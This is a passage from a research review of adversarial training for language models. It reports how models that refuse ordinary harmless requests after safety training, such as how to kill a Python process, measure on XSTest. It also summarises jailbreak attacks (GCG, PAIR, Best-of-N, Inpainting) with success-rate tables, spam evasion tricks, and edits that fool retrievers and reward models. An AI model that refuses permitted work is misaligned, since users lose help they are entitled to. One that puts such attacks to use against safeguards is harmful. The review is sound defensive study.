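Their best result was for Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO, against which none of the three main attacks succeeded. Zero successes in 40 requests is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

The perturbations themselves seem to matter. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained the small model Gemma with CAPO but left out the perturbations, the model became no more robust. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' loss under vector perturbations and their loss under GCG, though judging by the p-value, this seems to rest on only about four models.

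### Vectors and text compared on the same model

Hu and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), combines vector perturbations with varied harmful requests written by a separate text generator $G$. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim G}\Bigl[\max_{\delta} \; \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harm}} \mid x + \delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{safe}} \mid x + \delta)\Bigr] + \lambda D,$$

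where $D$ measures how far the model's outputs on harmless conversations have moved from those of the original model. They also trained one model with only the perturbations and another with only the generated requests.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests that were not in the training data. The four attack columns give attack success rates. "Any attack" is the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, including repeated sampling of the unaltered request. The last column is the share of 250 harmless requests that the model answered.

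| Training | Appended string (GCG) | Rewording (PAIR) | Random variations (Best-of-N) | Generated requests (Inpainting) | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Embeddings perturbed (CAT) | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Hidden layers perturbed (LAT) | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Generated requests only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
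| Both (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

Perturbing the embeddings reduced the success rate of random variations from 99% to zero but barely helped against generated requests. Training on generated text helped against generated requests but did little against random variations. Perturbing hidden layers, as latent adversarial training (LAT) does, worked no better than perturbing embeddings.

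DAT's low figure for "any attack" needs a qualification, because Inpainting uses the same kind of generated request that DAT trained on. Inpainting is therefore a level 1 test for DAT in the earlier table of unseen attacks, but a held-out attack for CAT. On the attacks neither method trained on, DAT and CAT performed about equally well on Llama. GCG succeeded more often against DAT than against CAT, and PAIR less often, but the differences were only four or five requests.

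The results for Qwen2.5-14B are better evidence that the generated text helps against other attacks. GCG succeeded 5% of the time after DAT and 9% after CAT. The rates were 0% and 14% for PAIR, and 2% and 11% for random variations.

The choice of generated requests also matters. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 requests for each topic and compared training on the 16 most effective with training on the 16 least effective. Inpainting then succeeded 22% of the time against the model trained on the most effective requests and 61% against the other. Both models answered about the same share of harmless requests. Welbl and colleagues had found the reverse for altered questions, perhaps because their successful swaps were more likely to be mislabeled. Hu and colleagues' training avoids that problem because refusal is the right label for every harmful request.

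### Which edits can a vector perturbation replace?

Hu and colleagues' results fit the idea that a model can fail on altered text for two different reasons. It may be fragile near an input it has trained on, or its training data may contain nothing like the new input. Vector perturbations address the first problem because they explore the area immediately around each training example. They can replace training on scrambled characters and appended strings, which exploit this fragility, even though those edits look nothing like a small shift of an embedding. Models trained with perturbations still need examples of new wording, and without them may comply when someone translates a request or changes its tense.

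Distractors in reading comprehension are closer to the second problem. So for distractors, perturbing the embeddings works mainly as regularization.

Vector perturbation also has no equivalent of a Should-Change edit. A person can see when a swapped name has made a question unanswerable, but nobody can determine the right output for a meaningless vector, so the original label is the only one available. Training a model to change its output therefore requires editing text, because perturbing vectors can only train it to keep the same output.

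### Learning from the model's own responses

The newest of these methods for chat models returns to text attacks. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026) argue that CAT and DAT teach a model one stock refusal but not how to stop once it has started to comply. They sampled 100,000 responses to unaltered harmful requests, all generated by the DAT version of Qwen, and 99.66% were identical. When they made the response begin with a few words of compliance, the model mostly continued with broken text.

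Their method, ASD, uses two copies of the model. The student receives an attacked request $x'$ and writes a response $y$. The teacher, a frozen copy, receives the original request $x$, which it usually refuses. At each position in the student's response, ASD compares the two copies' probabilities for the next word piece. Without some averaging and weighting, the loss is

$$L = \sum_t D\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x', y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\bigr) + \lambda \sum_t D\bigl(p_\theta(\cdot \mid b, z_{<t}) \,\|\, p_0(\cdot \mid b, z_{<t})\bigr).$$

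Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $y_{<t}$ is the response before position $t$. The first term applies only to harmful responses. The second, which Akhondzadeh and colleagues call the benign anchor, keeps the student close to the teacher on the response $z$ to a harmless request $b$.

If the expected total divergence between the student and teacher over the rest of a response is $K$, their probabilities of eventually refusing differ by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. If $K$ is 0.02, the difference is at most 0.1. The bound is useful only if the teacher would itself refuse from that point, and the actual loss is a simplified version of $K$, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the trained model is safe.

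The table shows their results on the same 100 harmful and 250 harmless requests that Hu and colleagues used.

| Model and training | Any attack | PAIR | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 100% | 92% | 84.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT | 44% | 35% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASD | 14% | 3% | 31.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DAT then ASD | 1% | 0% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, none | 100% | 70% | 80.0% |
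| Llama 3 8B, LAT | 96% | 56% | 52.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, DAT | 47% | 38% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, ASD | 8% | 0% | 44.0% |

ASD resisted the tested attacks much better than DAT, but it had trained on GCG, PAIR, random variations and Inpainting, while DAT had trained only on Inpainting. Much of ASD's advantage comes from PAIR. On Qwen, Inpainting succeeded equally often (11%) against both models, which had both trained on it. The results therefore show that ASD learns to resist known attacks on new requests, but not whether it protects against held-out attacks better than vector perturbations do.

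They also show how much a success rate depends on the attack's settings. PAIR succeeded against DAT's Llama in 8% of cases in Hu and colleagues' test and 38% in the second test. Its success rate against the undefended model also rose, from 30% to 70%, so the low rates in the first test were probably due in part to a weaker version of the attack.

### The cost in refusals of harmless requests

All of these methods made models refuse more harmless requests. XSTest includes 250 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process. Qwen answered 210 of them before training but only 78 after ASD. For requests that used a word such as "kill" in a harmless sense, its refusal rate rose from 8% to 68%. It sometimes called a request inappropriate and then gave the right commands anyway.

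Over-refusal can be seen as a form of over-stability. If an edit turns a dangerous question about killing into a question about software, the right output changes from a refusal to an answer, but an over-refusing model still refuses. Methods that train on text can have this problem too, and ASD, one such method, had the largest loss in the table. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the model trained only on generated text answered more harmless requests than the one trained only on perturbed embeddings (53.6% versus 46.4%), but it was far more vulnerable to random variations.

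Ordinary benchmarks barely reveal this side effect. Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, fell only from 78.9% to 78.2% after ASD. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that such tests usually omit the formatting that marks a conversation, and a model may refuse only when that formatting is present. For example, R2D2 had reasonable benchmark scores but refused the request "Tell me a story".

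The model did answer "Could you please tell me a story?", but the same polite wording also got it to answer a dangerous request. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly commands, so it had apparently learned to refuse commands. This resembles the shortcut BiDAF learned when every distractor came at the end of the passage. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed the same tendency in their own models, though these models refused far fewer harmless requests.

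Developers can trade some robustness for fewer refusals. Larger perturbations made Xhonneux and colleagues' models more robust but less useful. When Hu and colleagues adjusted DAT so that the trained model answered almost as many harmless requests as the original, it was still about as robust against Inpainting as models trained with earlier methods.

After one round of ASD, Llama answered 75.6% of the XSTest requests when its training included the benign anchor, a set of harmless requests, and none when it didn't. In the full Llama run, half of the anchor's 1,000 requests resembled harmful ones, and the share of XSTest requests answered fell by 36 points. It fell by 53 points for Qwen, whose anchor had only ordinary conversations. This suggests that the harmless examples should resemble the harmful ones, but the two runs also differed in the model and in the instructions given to the teacher.

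## Does curing over-sensitivity make over-stability worse?

Training a model to keep its answer after harmless edits can also teach it to keep its answer after edits that should change the answer. For example, some chat models refuse more harmless requests after adversarial training. For text classifiers, the main evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained models on synonym swaps and found that the models became more vulnerable to antonym swaps. However, this happened consistently with only one of the two training methods they tried, and other methods have reduced both over-sensitivity and over-stability.

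### Why a fixed distance causes trouble

Tramèr and colleagues developed the argument for images. Suppose a model gives the same output for every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. Let $\epsilon^*(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest input whose correct label differs from that of $x$. If $\epsilon$ is larger than $\epsilon^*(x)$, the model must be wrong somewhere within distance $\epsilon$, because the correct label changes there but the output doesn't.

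A smaller $\epsilon$ avoids this error but may leave the model over-sensitive. Suppose one edit changes the correct label at a distance of 0.3, while a harmless edit lies at a distance of 0.4. No choice of $\epsilon$ handles both, because a model that stays constant up to 0.4 also keeps its original output after the label-changing edit, when that output is wrong.

A better measure of distance would solve the problem if it placed every harmless edit closer to the unedited input than every label-changing one. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the original task, because anyone who had it could label a new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest labeled example.

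A model could in principle avoid both failures, since people handle both kinds of edit and a model that had learned the task perfectly would too. The argument only rules out achieving this by keeping the output constant within a fixed distance of the input when that distance doesn't match meaning.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. One published classifier was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct output on 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers altered 100 images automatically and 50 by hand within that limit, then asked people to label them. The classifier's labels matched people's for 63% of the automatically altered images and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee still held, but people saw a different digit in many of the altered images.

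A model with no defense did better than the robust ones. On the automatically altered images that people had relabeled, its labels matched theirs 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a robust model called Binary-ABS. Even training against changes of less than 0.1 per pixel made models more over-stable to changes of 0.3 or more. The argument from distance doesn't predict this, because it covers only errors inside the range where the model's output stays constant. Over-stability apparently spreads beyond the edits used in training.

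One explanation is that robust training favors crude features. The number of bright pixels helps identify an 8 in MNIST and survives large changes to the image. A model can rely on it and still score well on ordinary images. The general topic of a sentence might be a similar feature in text, since it survives both synonym and antonym swaps, but Chen and colleagues didn't test this.

### Antonyms can lie nearer than synonyms

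Text has the same mismatch between distance and meaning. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) showed that in GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, the nearest neighbor of "east" is "west", and "expensive" is closer to "cheaper" than to "costly". The paper's method, counter-fitting, moves the vectors of known synonyms closer together and those of known antonyms further apart. Afterwards, "cheaper" is no longer among the five nearest neighbors of "expensive".

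Embeddings of whole sentences can show the same reversal. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) includes a long sentence about grant funding that "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave a similarity of 0.98.

Part of the reason is that a negation usually changes fewer words than a paraphrase. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) compared restatements of a decision with reversals of it. Without controlling for shared words, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons. When the design separated word overlap from meaning, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36. Embeddings therefore reflect the change in meaning, but a large change in wording can outweigh it. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that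 larger embedding models are generally better at distinguishing a paraphrase from a negated sentence.

The uncontrolled comparison is the relevant one for adversarial training. Chen and colleagues let the synonym attack replace every word but let the antonym attack replace only one, so an edit that preserves the meaning can easily be farther from the original than one that changes it.

### Training on random synonyms

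The training method with the clearest trade-off is SAFER (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020). At each training step, it randomly replaces words with near-synonyms from a prepared list and keeps the original label. It doesn't search for replacements that fool the model.

SAFER can also guarantee that no combination of listed synonyms will change a prediction. To do this, it classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and takes the most common label. Let $g_1$ be the share of copies that receive this label and $g_2$ the share that receive the runner-up. From the overlap between the lists for different synonyms, Ye and colleagues calculate $q$, the most that an attacker can change either share. The prediction is safe if

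$$g_1 - g_2 - 2q > 0.$$

If 90% of copies receive the top label, 10% receive the runner-up and $q$ is 0.3, the result is $0.9 - 0.1 - 0.6 = 0.2$, so the prediction is safe. Ye and colleagues guaranteed a correct answer on 87.35% of film reviews with BERT. TextFooler reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy on such reviews to 20.1%.

This guarantee covers a list of words, not every point within some distance, so Tramèr's argument doesn't apply to it directly. A model could in principle treat "expensive" and "costly" alike and still react to "cheaper", but we would need experiments to find out whether it learns to do so.

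Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER on textual entailment, using MNLI, and on deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. They also tested A2T, Yoo and Qi's method, which searches for synonym swaps that fool the current model. The table gives attack success rates in percent. A synonym attack succeeds if the model changes its answer, and an antonym attack succeeds if the model keeps it.

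| Task and model | Synonym, ordinary training | Synonym, A2T | Synonym, SAFER | Antonym, ordinary training | Antonym, A2T | Antonym, SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 36.63 | 21.67 | 10.61 | 57.48 | 56.51 | 63.33 |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 30.86 | 19.78 | 10.00 | 55.86 | 56.84 | 67.15 |
| Duplicate questions, BERT | 21.16 | 14.71 | 4.83 | 44.94 | 36.27 | 50.10 |
| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa | 18.90 | 13.04 | 4.87 | 40.52 | 42.42 | 46.07 |

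SAFER greatly reduced the success of synonym attacks, but antonym attacks succeeded more often in all four cases. The same happened when Chen and colleagues trained BERT on two other datasets. Antonym success rose from 69.90% to 72.10% on SNLI and from 67.79% to 77.19% on MRPC, a smaller paraphrase dataset. Accuracy on ordinary data changed by less than one point in most cases and fell by 1.56 points for RoBERTa on MNLI, so measuring it would hardly have revealed the increase in antonym success.

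Training with smaller batches (fewer examples per update) strengthened both effects. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model overfits to the synonym edits.

### How far does the trade-off reach?

A2T shows no consistent trade-off. The success rate of antonym attacks on MNLI changed by about one point, down for BERT and up for RoBERTa. On duplicate questions it rose by 1.90 points for RoBERTa but fell by 8.67 for BERT, so BERT improved against both attacks. Chen and colleagues describe both A2T and SAFER as more vulnerable to antonym attacks. Both are more vulnerable than Chen and colleagues' own method, but A2T isn't generally more vulnerable than ordinary training.

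The two methods differ in several ways that could explain this. SAFER alters text throughout training. In its standard form, A2T adds altered versions of only some training examples and filters out swaps that change the meaning too much. A2T also protects less against synonyms, so it may avoid the trade-off only because it changes the model less. The A2T results seem to come from single runs, whereas most of the others are averages over three.

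The length of training may also matter. Chen and colleagues trained with SAFER for 15 epochs. Comparing their model with one trained for as long on unaltered text would show how much of the rise in antonym success comes from the synonyms.

The word lists matter too. Ye and colleagues built theirs from counter-fitted vectors, which should keep most antonyms out. Chen and colleagues say they follow this method but mention only GloVe vectors with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.8. If they used unadjusted vectors, some antonyms may have entered the lists as synonyms. SAFER would then have trained the models directly to ignore changes in meaning, and better lists might reduce the trade-off.

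The result also depends on how the edit changes the meaning. When Chen and colleagues added or removed a negation instead of swapping in an antonym, SAFER increased over-stability on duplicate questions but had no significant effect on MNLI. This may be because "not" is such a strong clue to contradiction in MNLI that synonym training doesn't weaken it.

### Unchecked antonyms

The most serious weakness is that nobody checked whether the antonym edits actually changed the correct label. Chen and colleagues chose tasks where a change is likely, and they left out MNLI pairs labeled neutral and question pairs that were not duplicates, because an antonym often leaves those labels the same. But they acknowledge that some of the remaining edits don't change the label either.

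When an edit doesn't change the correct answer, a model is right to keep its old answer, but the attack still counts as a success. Some of the 57.48% success rate against ordinary BERT must therefore come from correct answers. Some of the increase under SAFER could too, since a less over-sensitive model should keep its answer more often after these edits. Human labels, like those Tramèr and colleagues collected for their images, could be used to measure how many of the successful attacks are correct answers.

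Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *CLINE*, provide a partial check by testing on examples that people had edited to change the label. They compared ordinary training with FreeLB, which perturbs embeddings along the gradient. The table shows accuracy before and after switching to FreeLB. The synonym tests use a fixed set of TextFooler examples.

| Model and task | Synonym swaps | Label-changing edits by people |
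|---|---|---|
| BERT, film reviews | 88.7 → 91.9 | 89.8 → 87.7 |
| BERT, SNLI | 48.6 → 56.1 | 73.0 → 71.4 |
| RoBERTa, film reviews | 93.9 → 95.2 | 93.0 → 92.6 |
| RoBERTa, SNLI | 55.1 → 58.1 | 75.2 → 74.6 |

Accuracy on the label-changing edits fell in all four cases. These results appeared a year before the work by Chen and colleagues, who call theirs the first study of this trade-off in language processing. The results suggest that the trade-off is real and not confined to SAFER. It is small here, at most 2.1 points, and the two declines for RoBERTa could easily be chance.

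In one review that BERT got wrong only after FreeLB training, the reviewer fondly remembers the Muppets but calls the film dizzying and not worth an adult's time. Most of the wording is positive, but the verdict is negative. Wang and colleagues suggest that the trained model treated the few negative phrases as noise.

### Balanced Adversarial Training

Chen and colleagues' remedy, Balanced Adversarial Training (BAT), trains on both kinds of edit. It makes a synonym version $x_s$ and an antonym version $x_a$ of each input $x$, then trains the model to move its internal representation of $x_s$ closer to that of $x$ and its representation of $x_a$ further away. This is a form of contrastive learning, which teaches a model by comparing similar and dissimilar examples. Like SAFER, BAT picks its edits at random without checking whether they fool the model.

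The paper gives cosine similarity as the distance $d$ between two representations, but the formulas would then push synonyms apart and pull antonyms together. They make sense with

$$d(u,v) = 1 - \cos(u,v),$$

which is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Mrkšić and colleagues use this distance for counter-fitting.

The pairwise version of BAT treats the two edits separately:

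$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \alpha\, d(x, x_s) + \beta \max\bigl(0,\; m - d(x, x_a)\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input, though the paper omits its minus sign. The second term penalizes any distance between the original and the synonym version. The third penalizes an antonym version that lies closer to the original than the margin $m$. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the terms.

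The triplet version compares the two distances with each other:

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\; d(x, x_s) + m - d(x, x_a)\bigr)$$

Suppose the synonym version has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original and the antonym version 0.95. The distances are 0.10 and 0.05, so the antonym is nearer. With $m = 1$, the value Chen and colleagues chose, the triplet term before weighting is

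$$\max(0,\; 0.10 + 1 - 0.05) = 1.05.$$

If training raises the synonym similarity to 0.95 and lowers the antonym similarity to 0.30, the term falls to $0.05 + 1 - 0.70 = 0.35$. It reaches zero only when the antonym distance exceeds the synonym distance by 1, so training almost always keeps pushing the two distances apart.

Niu and Bansal's max-margin loss for dialogue made an old reply less probable after an edit that changed the meaning. BAT works on the representation instead. Neither method supplies the correct new answer.

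| Task and model | Synonym success, pairwise | Synonym success, triplet | Antonym success, pairwise | Antonym success, triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI, BERT | 26.70% | 25.70% | 35.47% | 34.25% |
| MNLI, RoBERTa | 27.29% | 27.54% | 38.68% | 33.02% |
| Duplicate questions, BERT | 16.00% | 15.73% | 22.46% | 16.24% |
| Duplicate questions, RoBERTa | 16.58% | 16.89% | 15.29% | 13.02% |

Both versions lowered the success rates of both attacks in every case, compared with ordinary training. For BERT on MNLI, the triplet version reduced the success rate of the antonym attack from 57.48% to 34.25% and that of the synonym attack from 36.63% to 25.70%. Its accuracy on ordinary data was 84.66%, slightly above the 84.01% from ordinary training.

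BAT protects against synonym attacks much less than SAFER does. In the same setting, SAFER lowered the success rate of these attacks to 10.61%, and BAT achieved less than half of that reduction. For RoBERTa on duplicate questions, BAT lowered the rate by only two points. Even A2T protected better against synonyms in all four cases. BAT therefore mainly reduces over-stability, without making over-sensitivity worse.

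The trade-off also appears within the method. When Chen and colleagues increased $\alpha$, which gives more weight to the synonyms, antonym attacks succeeded more often. Increasing $\beta$ made synonym attacks succeed slightly more often.

BAT also trains and tests on antonyms from the same database, WordNet, so its test is level 1 in the earlier table of unseen attacks. A model could do well on it by reacting to any antonym, whether or not it changes the answer. A good test would combine an antonym with a negation, for example by replacing "expensive" with "not cheap", which roughly preserves the meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* describes a paraphrase task of this kind, but Chen and colleagues didn't try one.

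### Contrast during pretraining

CLINE, the method that gives Wang and colleagues' paper its name, applies a similar idea before the model learns a particular task. It continues RoBERTa's pretraining on books and Wikipedia, replacing about 40% of the word pieces in one copy of a sentence with synonyms and related forms, and about 20% in another with antonyms or random words. "Batman is a fictional superhero" might become "Batman is a real-life superhero". If $h$, $h_s$ and $h_a$ are the vectors for the original and the two altered copies, the contrastive part of the loss is

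$$-\log \frac{e^{h \cdot h_s}}{e^{h \cdot h_s} + e^{h \cdot h_a}}.$$

The loss is small when the original text matches the synonym copy much better than the antonym copy. The model also has to identify which words were replaced, so it can't ignore the edits.

CLINE was more accurate than RoBERTa by an average of 1.6 points on four sets of label-changing edits and by about half a point on four sets of synonym attacks. The tests used TextFooler and edits written by people, which the training didn't include, so they are more demanding than BAT's. But Wang and colleagues chose each model's learning rate by its score on the label-changing test sets, which probably inflates the results. Adding FreeLB training to CLINE raised its accuracy on synonym attacks further, but they didn't report results for the combination on label-changing edits.

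### Both failures in the same model

Comparisons between models don't show that those with more over-sensitivity have less over-stability, as we would expect if the two failures were simply opposite ends of one scale. *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, 2021) found both failures in systems that grade essays, which relied on a few words that often occur in essays with a certain score. Such a model overreacts when those words change and ignores changes to the rest of the text, so a single weakness can produce both failures.

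*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that score how well captions match images. For CLIP and related models, paraphrasing a caption changed the score little, and the original caption scored clearly higher than one with a changed meaning. The original SigLIP models' scores changed more under paraphrasing, and these models ranked the original caption above the changed one at a rate close to chance.

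Thatikonda and colleagues provide similar evidence for recent language models. On ordering puzzles, Qwen3-4B switched between right and wrong answers in 4.0% of cases after one harmless edit, and repeated its old answer in 3.4% of cases after an edit that changed the solution. Both rates were higher for Gemma 3 1B, at 19.4% and 24.0%. Gemma 3 4B does not fit this pattern, since it had the highest rate of switching, 31.5%, but repeated its old answer in only 13.1% of cases.

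These comparisons can't rule out a trade-off in training, because a more capable model will tend to do better on both tests. Ruling one out requires testing the same model before and after training, as Chen and colleagues did. In the most encouraging recent result of this kind, Vashistha and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on edited conversations, which made it more accurate on both kinds of edit. Unlike SAFER, their training included examples where a small edit changed the correct answer, and unlike BAT, it gave the model the new answer.

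## Does training on one kind of attack protect against another?

Training on one attack usually protects a model against attacks that make similar changes, but much less against attacks that make different ones. Most gains in the earlier sections came from tests at level 1 or 2 in the table of unseen attacks, which used new examples of the training attack or a variant of the same generator. Fewer studies have tested levels 3 and 4, where the attack comes from a different procedure or a different family, and some of those tests were easier than they first appear.

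### Transfer between word substitutions

In 2021, Yoo and Qi tested whether training on one word-substitution attack protects against others. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on film and business reviews and on SNLI, using two versions of their attack. A2T takes replacement words from counter-fitted vectors, which place synonyms close together. A2T-MLM uses BERT to predict which words would fit in place of the original.

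Training on either version of the attack made the other less successful. Yoo and Qi found this surprising, but the two versions have almost everything else in common. Both use the gradient to choose which words to replace, keep the part of speech and check similarity of meaning with the same small network. This test therefore falls between level 2 and level 3. Yoo and Qi also report that the training helped against other word-substitution attacks, which is level 3.

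Some of this protection may come from simply training on extra text, rather than from the attacks themselves. Yoo and Qi also trained models on text that software had translated into German and back, without trying to fool any model. This could also lower the success rates of both attacks, although on the smallest dataset such extra text sometimes made models less robust.

The two versions differed more in their effect on ordinary text. Training on A2T sometimes improved accuracy on ordinary data or on text from another domain (level 5), while training on A2T-MLM tended to lower both. False labels could explain the difference, since they are more common when a language model proposes the replacement words.

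### Spam messages with altered characters

Salman and colleagues measured transfer by training on two attacks on spam text messages (held in) and keeping seven others only for testing (held out). One held-in attack inserts a random letter into a word, and the other inserts invisible characters, such as zero-width spaces.

They applied the two attacks to 10% of the spam in the training data, added the results to the full original training set and trained BERT with the same settings as before. For comparison, they trained another BERT on the full range of attacks. The difference between the two models shows how much accuracy a model loses when it hasn't seen an attack in training.

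The table gives the percentage of altered spam messages that each model recognized as spam.

| Attack | Level for the two-attack model | Ordinary training | Two attacks | Full range of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | 1 | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Insert invisible characters | 1 | 94.9 | 98.7 | 94.6 |
| Insert a space | 3 | 94.1 | 96.4 | 98.7 |
| Delete a letter | 3 | 95.2 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
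| Swap two letters | 3 | 95.9 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Use a similar symbol, such as "0" for "o" | 3 | 96.4 | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| Replace a word | 4 | 97.2 | 99.2 | 98.9 |
| Insert codes that reverse the displayed text | 4 | 86.5 | 94.2 | 98.2 |
| Use look-alike letters from other alphabets | 4 | 41.3 | 79.7 | 99.5 |

Salman and colleagues put five attacks, from inserting a space to replacing a word, in the same class as inserting a letter. On all five, the two-attack model came within 2.3 percentage points of the model trained on the full range. It fell 4.0 points short of that model on reversed text and 19.8 points short on look-alike letters.

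The evidence for transfer within a class is weak because these attacks had little effect even on the model with ordinary training, which came within 4.6 points of full training on all five. The misspelling attacks could change only one character per word, and only in words from a list of 500 common in spam. Replacing a word belongs to a different family from misspelling one, so it would have been a good test of transfer, but the ordinary model already caught 97.2% of those messages.

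Transfer to look-alike letters was better than the 19.8-point gap suggests. The two-attack model gained 38.4 points of accuracy on them, about two-thirds of the 58.2 points that full training added. On inserted spaces, supposedly an attack of the same class, it gained only half as much as full training did. The gap on look-alike letters is large mostly because the ordinary model did so badly on them.

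A person would see little difference between replacing "o" with "0" and replacing a Latin "a" with its Cyrillic look-alike. For BERT, the Cyrillic letter is a different character that rarely appears inside an English word, whereas real spam often contains digits used as letters. This may explain part of the difference in accuracy, although the look-alike attack also wasn't limited to one character per word.

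The gains may have another cause. Salman and colleagues altered only spam, so every altered message in the training data had the label "spam". The model could therefore have learned to treat strange characters as a sign of spam without learning to read the words behind them. This shortcut would have raised the score because the attacked test messages were all spam too. A test on altered legitimate messages would show whether the model relied on it.

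The model still let through nearly all ordinary legitimate messages, so it wasn't just labelling everything as spam. Salman and colleagues combined it with two other classifiers and flagged a message if any of the three classified it as spam. This combination flagged only 2.94% of these legitimate messages, so the model alone can't have flagged more than that. The combination also caught 88.6% of the messages with look-alike letters, compared with 79.7% for the model alone.

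The result for reversed text matters less in practice. When Salman and colleagues sent such messages between real phones, invisible characters and look-alike letters survived, but the special codes used to reverse text didn't.

### Edited words and inserted text

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, provide a stronger test, because they ran a new search for adversarial examples against every trained model. They studied models that give a text a score:

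- A retriever turns a query and a passage into vectors and scores how close they are. Theirs was a version of BERT with 110 million parameters.
- A reranker reads the query and a passage together and scores how relevant the passage is. Theirs was Qwen3-0.6B.
- A reward model scores a chatbot's response, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Theirs was Llama-3.2-3B.

Failure is easy to define for models that score text. Such a model fails if an edit makes an irrelevant passage score higher than a relevant one, or a rejected response score higher than the one people preferred.

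Three attacks edit the existing text. Simple edits insert, delete or swap characters and words. Gradient swaps use HotFlip, which uses the model's gradient to choose replacement word pieces. Language-model swaps choose replacements that fit the context. At each step, the search tries 256 edited versions and keeps the best 16, for up to 512 steps. In one example, the query is about whether caffeine is a narcotic and the passage is about trees. The passage reached first place after 40 gradient swaps or 407 simple edits, by which point much of it was gibberish.

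The other two attacks insert text. The first adds an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage or preferred response, and succeeds if the score rises at all. The second adds the query to an irrelevant passage, and succeeds if the passage then ranks first. The second attack doesn't apply to reward models.

To train against edits and inserted sentences, Tamber and colleagues altered each text once and penalized any increase in its score:

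$$L = L_0 + w \max\bigl(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\bigr)^2$$

Here $L_0$ is the ordinary loss, $s(x)$ the score of the original text, $s(x')$ the score of the altered text and $w$ the weight of the penalty. If an edit raises the score from 2.0 to 2.3, the penalty before weighting is $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and if it lowers the score, there is no penalty. For inserted queries, the penalty applies when an irrelevant passage containing the query scores higher than a relevant one.

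Another method trained models on embeddings perturbed along the gradient. A combined method used simple edits, gradient swaps, insertions and perturbed embeddings. No training method used language-model swaps.

The first three result columns show the average number of steps the search needed, counting a failed search as 512, so higher is better. The last two show attack success rates, so lower is better.

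| Model and training | Simple edits, steps | Gradient swaps, steps | Language-model swaps, steps | Inserted sentence | Inserted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2% | 4.31% |
| Retriever, simple edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5% | 3.48% |
| Retriever, gradient swaps | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2% | 3.74% |
| Retriever, embeddings | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2% | 3.99% |
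| Retriever, insertions | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2% | 1.70% |
| Retriever, combined | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4% | 1.28% |
| Reranker, ordinary | 122 | 61.8 | 87.6 | 21.1% | 3.08% |
| Reranker, simple edits | 270 | 106 | 115 | 23.0% | 3.05% |
| Reranker, gradient swaps | 202 | 178 | 111 | 21.8% | 2.96% |
| Reranker, embeddings | 168 | 76.2 | 90.9 | 20.1% | 3.29% |
| Reranker, insertions | 112 | 52.4 | 82.5 | 0.20% | 0.03% |
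| Reranker, combined | 273 | 151 | 116 | 0.32% | 0.03% |
| Reward model, ordinary | 97.9 | 93.8 | 48.6 | 2.33% | – |
| Reward model, simple edits | 256 | 176 | 71.4 | 1.79% | – |
| Reward model, gradient swaps | 226 | 258 | 76.2 | 2.04% | – |
| Reward model, embeddings | 148 | 123 | 65.8 | 1.99% | – |
| Reward model, insertions | 163 | 142 | 73.5 | 0.03% | – |
| Reward model, combined | 276 | 272 | 83.1 | 0.03% | – |

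Training on edits or perturbed embeddings gave little protection against inserted text (level 4). Inserted sentences succeeded against the reranker 21.1% of the time after ordinary training, and between 20.1% and 23.0% of the time after training on simple edits, gradient swaps or perturbed embeddings. Training on insertions lowered the rate to 0.20%.

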